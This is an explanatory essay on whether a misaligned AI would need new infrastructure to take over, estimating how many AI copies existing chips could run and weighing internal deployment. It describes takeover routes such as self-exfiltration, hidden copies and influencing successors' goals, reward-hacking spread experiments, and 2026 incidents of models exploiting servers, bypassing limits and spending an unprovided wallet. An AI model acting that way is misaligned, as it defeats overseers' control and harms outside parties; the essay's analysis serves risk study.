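# Would a Misaligned AI Need New Physical Infrastructure to Take Over?

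## What does it mean to say that a takeover needs new infrastructure?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or many copies of one, gains decisive power over human affairs against people's will. AI systems run on physical machines, and the largest installations fill buildings and draw as much electricity as a town. Some plans for controlling AI therefore focus on hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one in which governments would gather every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could train a dangerous model in secret. An AI preparing to seize power might also need more computers, more electricity and eventually its own factories, and somebody might notice the construction.

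Several writers expect a takeover to involve visible physical activity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, argues that an AI which killed everyone today would also kill the people who run its power plants and make its chips, so it would first have to learn their work and test that it could do it. An AI practising chip manufacture or grid maintenance would be much easier to catch than one lying about its goals. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise argues that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. On this view, the warning sign would be a data centre, power station or robot factory that nobody can account for.

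Others expect a takeover to run on computers that are already running. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had developed something better. Until then, its copies would run in companies' existing data centres and it would take control of existing industrial machines, so satellite images would show no new buildings.

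### Models, weights and chips

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers, and inference means running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run as many copies of the model as the chips allow.

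Companies that sell access to a model run it on a large number of chips, called their inference fleet. Part of the fleet usually serves internal deployment, which is the developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before public release. Self-exfiltration is when an AI copies its own weights to computers that its developer does not control.

Chips differ in performance, so analysts measure computing capacity, or compute, in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of a single H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a newer chip may count as several. The world already has millions of H100e.

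### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. "Goal" here describes what the system reliably does and does not imply consciousness. Ordinary training can produce misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped produce, gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at answering correctly.

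Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This category is wider than takeover, since an AI that had spread to thousands of machines and could not be deleted would be out of control even if it governed nothing. The definition also allows for a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, but Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active form, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight.

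They name three conditions for it. The AI must have sufficient capabilities, among them planning over long periods, deceiving people and evading oversight. It must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing or the authority to make payments. Construction is not among the conditions. The closest is the ability to make and maintain copies of itself, which requires hardware that can belong to someone else.

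Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of those Bengio and colleagues survey call loss of control implausible, because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. The split comes from different expectations about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the day could not cause a loss of control, partly because they could not work on their own for long enough. That limitation was shrinking quickly, since by the same account the length of task that AI agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

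Individuals' estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe from Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10–25%), and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%). It also reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls all such figures wild guesses. They are hard to compare, because some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and some of the feared routes start with humans misusing AI. None of these figures helps much in working out what a misaligned AI would have to build if it did try to take over.

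The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control, whether or not they have noticed. The idea comes from Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover*, which uses it slightly more broadly for the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. Kokotajlo thinks that day could come years before takeover in the obvious sense, in which AIs have firm political control of the world and monopolise violence. In one example, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to keep them out of positions of power. Barnett, who applies the term to governments' ability to restrain AI development, adds that nobody can currently say where such points lie, and that we may recognise one only after passing it.

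### Three kinds of infrastructure

"Infrastructure" covers at least three things in this debate, and an AI would depend on each of them in a different way.

- **Chips and data centres.** These are what an AI runs on. They exist in large numbers and, measured by performance, most of them sit in relatively few large sites.
- **Electricity and networks.** A data centre without power stops at once, and one without a network connection can affect little outside its walls. People run the power plants, repair the lines and replace the parts that break.
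- **Mines, factories and robots.** These replace the chips, the power plants and the cables as they wear out. A handful of plants make nearly all high-end chips, and AI Impacts points out that much of the know-how in that supply chain exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on by apprenticeship.

An AI could not run for even a minute without electricity, but it could run for a long time without controlling any mines or factories, as long as people kept operating them. A lack of mines and factories would affect an AI last, even though they would take the most work to build.

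A takeover needs new infrastructure, in the sense used here, only if it would fail with just the infrastructure that people had already built for their own purposes by the time it began. The answer can therefore change from year to year without any AI doing anything. AI companies are building data centres for commercial reasons, and each data centre or humanoid robot that people install before a takeover begins is one that a misaligned AI would not have to build.

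### Four stages

Much of the disagreement comes from writers having different parts of a takeover in mind, so it helps to divide the process into four stages.

The first is **running without supervision**, where copies of the AI pursue its own goals and nobody is checking them or able to stop them. This takes chips, power and a network connection, all of which already exist. The second is **gaining decisive power**, through any mix of persuasion, money, cyberattack or force. The third is **holding that power**, which means preventing people from taking it back, keeping the electricity on and replacing broken equipment. The fourth is **surviving without people**, which requires self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough machinery to maintain and multiply themselves if every human died.

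The claim that a takeover needs new infrastructure may be false of the first stage and true of the fourth. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), a published conversation between an AI forecaster and a technology journalist, Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone, which an AI would need to drive humanity fully extinct. She expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy. Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, writing in Scientific American, also counts the ability to carry on without human support among the things an AI would need to wipe out humankind. Both statements are about extinction, and neither implies that people would still be in charge up to that point.

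The same goes for two sceptical arguments recorded in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed opinions on AI risk. One was that AI cannot sustain itself without human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. The other was that a runaway AI would need more energy and material than the Earth has. Someone could accept the first argument and still expect people to lose control, since an AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them working. The second applies only to scenarios that require planetary-scale industry.

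*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which an uncontrolled AI hacks humanoid robots that companies have already made, uses them to subdue resistance, and only then gradually re-establishes infrastructure under its exclusive control. In that scenario, the first unexplained factory would appear after the takeover could no longer be stopped, so it would be useless as a warning. The scenario assumes that people have already produced robots in useful numbers, and *Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that the robots of early 2025 were rudimentary.

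AI Impacts has a good reply to this, which is that an AI may acquire things in a different order from the one in which it needs them. An AI with long-term goals would be risking its future if it seized power before knowing whether it could keep the chip plants running. A cautious one would want to test those skills beforehand, while people were still around to notice. The weakness of this reply is that it assumes the AI must soon do without people, when it could instead persuade or coerce the workers it needs. AI Impacts considers this and thinks it would be much harder than winning over a small chosen group, because the relevant workers are numerous and widely scattered. But most of them already go to work for reasons unrelated to who holds power.

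### The argument in steps

The case against relying on construction as a warning sign can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing compute can run enough capable copies of a misaligned AI.
2. The AI can get the use of that compute.
3. Those copies can end human control without building anything.
4. Therefore, watching for construction misses the event.

Premise 1 depends on how much AI work existing chips could do, and on whether a fixed stock of them would be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, were running at any given time in August 2025. This count settles little, as the site acknowledges, because one instance is not equivalent to one person. The premise also depends heavily on the word "capable", since a million copies of a model that cannot plan a takeover are no closer to achieving one than a single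 copy is.

Premise 2 could be true in two broad ways. The AI could act from the computers it already runs on, inside its developer's fleet or its customers' systems, or it could escape and use rented or hijacked machines. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent maintains paid access to models on one or more commercial services, so it needs neither stolen weights nor its own chips.

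Premise 3 is the hardest to test because nobody has seen an AI takeover. It depends on how people could lose control without new infrastructure. It also depends on whether an AI would eventually have to build its own power plants, factories and robots, because an AI that foresaw the need might start early.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion as worded is too strong. The premises establish that a takeover could go ahead without construction, but an AI that could build might still do so, for speed or for safety. They support only the weaker conclusion that an absence of suspicious building sites would not prove we are safe. How much this matters depends on what watching for new data centres can detect, and finding a building is only part of the job. The research group Epoch AI, whose satellite search for data centres is the subject of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America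 for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. If the danger lies in what existing machines are doing, the useful signs would have to come from records of what the chips are running, who is paying for them and what the AI systems on them have permission to do.

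## How much AI work could existing chips do, and would a fixed stock be enough?

The first premise, that existing compute can run enough capable copies of a misaligned AI, depends partly on how many chips exist. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined performance of about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these were running, because data centres take weeks or months to install new chips. Epoch AI puts the working total at about 16 million H100e if installation took one quarter and 12 million if it took two. Both numbers are rough, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares chips by their peak speed on paper and does not subtract retired chips, although retirements probably make little difference when most of the stock is so new.

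The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. If total 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, the cumulative total will pass 50 million H100e around the end of the year.

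Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese firms rent abroad.

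The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, and Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
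| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the compute that was running. Smaller AI companies and social media recommender systems probably used much of the rest. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, including training, so its inference fleet at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100e. An AI that could also direct the research half would have about twice as much compute, since the same chips can usually do both jobs.

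### Turning chips into workers

It is hard to tell from a number of chips how much work they can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to convert OpenAI's inference fleet, then about 480,000 H100e, into a number of "digital workers". It estimated how many tokens the fleet produced in a day and divided that by the number of tokens in a human working day. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of a word.

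The daily output was estimated in two ways, from hardware and from traffic. An H100 has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so 480,000 of them could perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Chips that run language models rarely get near their peak, and Epoch AI assumed that they reach 5% to 30% of it, or around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the traffic estimate, ChatGPT was sending perhaps 4 billion messages a day. If each was 4,000 tokens long and other companies' software added another 25%, the total was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

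Converting tokens into human work is harder. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers, but only if a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token of human thought. The alternative conversion uses tests by METR, an organisation that times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would amount to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

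Epoch AI combined the conversions into a median estimate of 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100e, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is very uncertain.

OpenAI's inference fleet was 1.8 times as large by December 2025. If nothing else changed, it could then have supported about 13 million AI workers. Another fourfold increase during 2026, matching the growth of the two previous years, would raise that to about 50 million. A misaligned AI would be unlikely to get the whole fleet, but 1% of the December 2025 fleet, about 8,700 H100e, could still support around 127,000 AI workers, with a range from 7,000 to more than 5 million. For comparison, Epoch AI guesses that the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people in total.

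Other estimates divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is very uncertain, then 10²⁵ operations a day would run about 116,000 brains, or roughly 100,000. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the numbers in its article imply a ratio of 60 to 70. Even this ratio overstates the difference, because the token conversions count each 24 hours of chip time as three eight-hour shifts, while the brain conversion counts it as one brain working around the clock. If the brain conversion also counted shifts, it would give about 350,000 workers, and the gap would fall to a factor of 20. The same method would give about 6,000 workers on 1% of the December 2025 fleet.

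### Earlier forecasts

The idea that a newly trained AI could immediately run as an enormous number of copies predates these estimates. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, and that it would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computation used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. By using that much computation again, whoever trained the system could run some 300 million copies for a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. The essay uses this count to argue that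 AIs without bodies could still overpower humanity, though the count alone doesn't establish that.

The figure of hundreds of millions of copies comes largely from the assumed size of the training run. The largest run listed in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 2,000 times smaller than the run Karnofsky assumes. With the same compute per copy, that many operations would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's argument is about a future in which developers have far more compute than they do today, so it is not an estimate of what present chips can do.

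In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. The table behind this forecast gives somewhat lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or roughly 30 times human speed. The 6% amounts to about 1 million H100e, mostly from specialised inference chips that did not exist when Dean was writing.

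This forecast's hardware estimates have held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026, and the actual stock is slightly ahead of that. The estimated number of copies is more speculative because it also assumes that AI research speeds up so much in 2027 that the best model shrinks to a fifth of its size while becoming far more intelligent.

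Dean's calculation also shows that the number of copies a set of chips can run depends on how fast each copy needs to be. For example, an operator might have a model with 10 trillion parameters (weights) and 1,000 of the projected 2027 chips, which together equal about 100,000 H100s in processing performance. To run as many copies as possible, the operator could put the whole model on each chip and fill the remaining memory with separate conversations. This would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. To run faster copies, the operator could spread the model over each group of ten chips and give each group only ten conversations at a time. This would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, which is 30 times as fast, but total output would be about a fifteenth as large. An AI that had to finish something before people could react might accept the lower output.

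### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI notes that a digital worker counts only for tasks that the model can do. This limit matters more for a takeover than for the ordinary economy, because a company can give the easy half of a job to AI and leave the rest to its staff, while a misaligned AI would have to manage every step of its plan or get somebody else to do it. Current systems still have gaps in what they can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 researchers there tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

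But a large population of AIs could help close such gaps. Millions of copies that pooled what they learned from their work would gain experience much faster than any human workforce. They could also do some things no person can, so measuring their capacity in human workers may understate what they could achieve.

Another objection is that the first AIs good enough to be dangerous might be very expensive to run. Models can often solve harder problems if they use more tokens to think, so a company might match top human experts by spending heavily on each answer, well before it could do so cheaply. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a leading company has $15 million of compute to spend every hour, a top expert costs $300 an hour, and the AI costs ten times as much per hour but works four times as many hours. The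 company could then run the equivalent of only 20,000 experts. The $15 million figure was a projection for about 2027, made when OpenAI was spending around $5 billion a year. It looks reasonable, since OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour, and its spending has been growing about threefold a year.

Twenty thousand top experts would be a formidable research organisation, but if a misaligned AI could run only 1% of them unnoticed, it would have 200, and the first premise would look much weaker. The shortage might not last. The same post points out that about a year and a half after GPT-4, GPT-4o mini did roughly the same work at a hundredth of the price. At that pace or faster, 20,000 experts could become a million in around a year, and in the discussion below the post, the author thought the shortage might be over within three months. Whether a three-month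 delay matters depends on whether people would notice anything in that time.

Memory also limits the number of copies, especially for long, complicated work. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of everything the model has read and written so far in that task. Many tasks can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own record, which gets longer as the task goes on. So on long tasks, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

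Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how input length affects the number of tokens that all of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, about 40% of world AI compute, could produce. The estimate assumes they run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000, typical of a coding agent, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million, a fortieth of the output with 8,000. An AI working through a complicated plan over days or weeks would probably have inputs near the long end of this range.

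At 500 million tokens a second, the Blackwell chips would support 5 million to 54 million workers if a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, as in METR's tasks. That is about one to seven workers per H100e, compared with the 15 implied by the October 2025 estimate. This is only a rough check, because Kimi may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the same work. By the same method, 1% of OpenAI's inference fleet would support 6,000 to 60,000 workers on long tasks, which is still a large organisation.

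These chips are also already in use, so a misaligned AI would mostly have to take compute from existing users. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, and that Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours.

### Would a fixed stock be enough?

Suppose that a misaligned AI had the use of 100,000 H100e and never got any more. At 15 workers per H100e that would be 1.5 million workers, and the number would hold up for as long as the chips lasted, which is generally several years. Its share of the world's compute would shrink much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued from the end of 2025, the share after *t* years would be

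100,000 ÷ (20 million × 3.3ᵗ),

which is 0.5% at the start, 0.15% after one year and just under 0.05% after two. With growth of 2.5 times a year, closer to the recent trend in sales, it would be 0.08% after two years.

Even these figures probably overstate what old chips can do. H100e measures only arithmetic, but newer chips also have better memory and faster communication with one another, which matter most for long tasks. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. At the faster rate, a 0.5% share would shrink to about 0.02% in two years. OpenAI's entire fleet in late 2023 came to about 100,000 H100e, which would have been 6% of its fleet two years later.

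How much a shrinking share matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. Some goals take a fixed amount of work. If a certain piece of research or number of conversations would be enough, 1.5 million workers can do as much in 2027 as in 2025. Other goals involve competition. A defender who uses AI to find and repair software flaws gets stronger as the world's compute grows, and so do rival businesses if the AI is trying to make money. The alignment researcher Jan Leike notes that an AI that had escaped to a fixed set of machines would also become outdated as developers released better models.

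The share held by an AI with a fixed stock of chips would therefore shrink, but slowly, falling only from 0.5% to about 0.28% in six months. This would hardly affect a takeover that took months, but in one that took several years, the AI would have to find more compute or make better use of what it had.

Better software is one way to get more work from a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If the ninefold annual fall came entirely from software, 100,000 H100e could do 81 times as much work after two years, while the world's hardware grew about 11-fold.

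A misaligned AI limited to existing chips could not rely on all of this fall in cost. Part of it comes from cheaper and better chips, which a fixed stock would not include. Much of the rest comes from replacing a model with a smaller one that performs equally well. GPT-4o mini, for example, was a different model from GPT-4, with different weights. A misaligned AI would have no guarantee that such a replacement shared its goals. It would have to train a smaller successor itself, which takes compute and expertise, and it would face its own version of the alignment problem.

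Improvements that leave the model unchanged tend to be smaller. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 1.6 to 2 times, and most providers probably use the technique already. Software improvements also don't increase the AI's share if everyone else has them. The AI would have to discover better methods and keep them to itself, which is possible with a million capable researchers but much harder with 200.

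The other way an AI could avoid being limited to a fixed stock is to run inside a company that keeps getting more chips. OpenAI rented enough from cloud providers to grow its compute about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, faster than the world total. An AI that used 1% of OpenAI's fleet throughout would have gone from about 1,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 17,000 at the end of 2025 without ordering any chips. At that rate, the whole fleet grows by 1% every two and a half days. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has also been rising fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

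This seems the stronger of the two replies, because it requires no scientific breakthrough and no purchases that would look odd. It does depend on construction that people have planned and paid for. It would fail if the boom ended, and Epoch AI doubts that growth on this scale can continue for many more years unless AI transforms the economy. But a slowdown would also slow everyone else, so the AI's share would fall less quickly.

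A bigger difficulty is that the company decides which model runs on the new chips. AI developers now replace their leading models several times a year, so an AI that relied on the company's growth for more chips could lose all its chips at the next release. To keep its position, it would need a successor with the same goals or a way to keep running after the company believed it had been replaced.

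## Could an AI act from the computers it already runs on?

The second premise was that a misaligned AI can gain access to existing compute. The simplest way would be to stay on the computers it already runs on. Every copy of a commercial model runs on chips that somebody powers, cools and pays for, and many copies now have permission to browse the web, write software and spend money. An AI that used those permissions for its own ends would not need to steal its weights or find another computer. How much it could accomplish depends on whether its copies are serving customers or working inside the company that developed it.

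### Copies that serve customers

An ordinary chatbot session is a poor base for a takeover, which would probably require months of planning and a division of labour among many copies. Sessions are separate, short and directed by users. A copy answering a question about tax cannot see the millions of other conversations running on the same fleet of computers. When the conversation ends, that copy stops, and the next one starts from nothing unless the product saves some kind of memory.

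Copies of one model can act alike without communicating because they have the same weights. If training had left a model with a tendency to steer people in some direction, every copy would have it. But copies that cannot communicate cannot divide up a job or change plans when one of them fails. A tendency strong enough to matter would also have many chances to show up, in the developer's tests and during use.

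The objection is weaker for personal agents, which keep working between conversations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Meta has a rival agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Sessions with such agents are no longer short, and users no longer direct every step. The sessions are still mostly separate, although agents that can send email can also write to one another.

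Researchers can partly test whether contact between agents would make much difference. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether they pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

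When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced further cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

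Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

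These results are a problem for anyone who tests one copy of a model and assumes that a thousand copies will behave the same way. The models were ordinary released ones, with unchanged weights. But copying a trick that gets work accepted is very different from sharing a plan, and several findings suggest that the spread has limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Warnings from honest agents also helped, keeping cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

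Real incidents leave similar doubts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that found a message board where other agents were sharing exploits. It cautions that it is unclear how strong the spread was, because an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

Vaid's agents also shared a record of each other's work, which customers' agents usually lack. A business may well give its team of agents such a record, but strangers' personal agents do not share one by default, so the study applies better to teams within one organisation than to a whole fleet. Ten million personal agents would also have permission to use a great deal of email and money between them, but none of them can normally access the machines that run the model or the code that trains the next one, whereas copies inside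 the developer often can.

### Copies that work inside the developer

Most of what outsiders have written about internal deployment builds on *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Its argument has four parts.

AI developers use their newest models internally first. They can start as soon as a model is useful, and they may have reasons to delay its release. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Keeping it private also hides the company's progress from competitors. Stix and colleagues think developers will likely use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. For example, a powerful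 research model that was available only inside OpenAI was, according to the company, the main driver of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These models may also have wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists access to company resources and the ability to change code and run commands. Staff may discover what a model can do by working with it before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Companies also weaken some safeguards deliberately. To find out how well a model can hack, a company has to switch off the safeguards that stop it from hacking.

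A model that helps with AI research may write training code, choose data, run experiments or grade other models' answers, all to produce a more capable model that can take over its job. An AI could lose all its chips whenever the company replaced it, but one that worked on its own successor might be able to influence the successor's goals. This would be technically hard, since developers themselves cannot reliably give a model the goals they want, and the AI would have to do it without its colleagues noticing.

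Finally, few outsiders can check any of this. Millions of people use a released model and independent researchers look for its faults, but outsiders mostly know only what the company publishes about an internal one. Apollo Research contrasts AI with chemistry, biology and aviation, where rules govern how companies handle dangerous products before they reach the market. Some AI laws may also apply to internal use, depending on how courts read the word "deploy".

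Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could end badly. The first is loss of control to a "scheming" AI, one that covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally. It could gradually make itself hard to remove from the company's infrastructure, alter the training of later models and keep hidden copies of itself, until people could no longer intervene. The second is that the company, or a small group within it, uses its private lead in AI to gain economic and political power, and perhaps to carry out a coup. People would be in charge in the second case, so it is not an AI takeover in the sense used here. But it could also happen without new construction, and outsiders might find it hard to distinguish from the first.

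This argument was about the future when Apollo Research published it in April 2025. The best evidence of heavy internal use that Stix and colleagues could cite was that AI systems had generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading work is a much bigger role than generating code for it, though people still supervised what Claude did. The estimate's precision is doubtful because it relied partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But even if the true share were half as large, Claude would be directing a substantial part of the effort to build its successors.

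If an internal model were scheming, which none of this establishes, it would have substantial resources to use, including the half of its developer's compute that goes to research rather than to customers.

### What models did without permission in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published cases in which their models took unauthorised actions during testing, training or internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups its cases into four kinds. Claude used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the real-world impact was minimal and that it briefed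 the White House and notified each agency.

The police complained about a form submitted by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Southern (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

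Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, and staff did not discover a fourth incident, from January, until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using automatic filters to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing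 else as bad.

These records are an advantage of keeping an AI on the company's own machines. The evidence was there when somebody finally looked, although nobody had looked for seven months. The second search also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, which is reasonable for clumsy faults but much less so if the model is hiding something.

OpenAI started a similar series in September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under the company's new disclosure rules, and by 16 October OpenAI's disclosures page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them dated from May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI classed two of the latest four as critical. In one, an internal model downloaded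 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. In the other, a model looking up public data ended up changing live systems. On 26 June, a third model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

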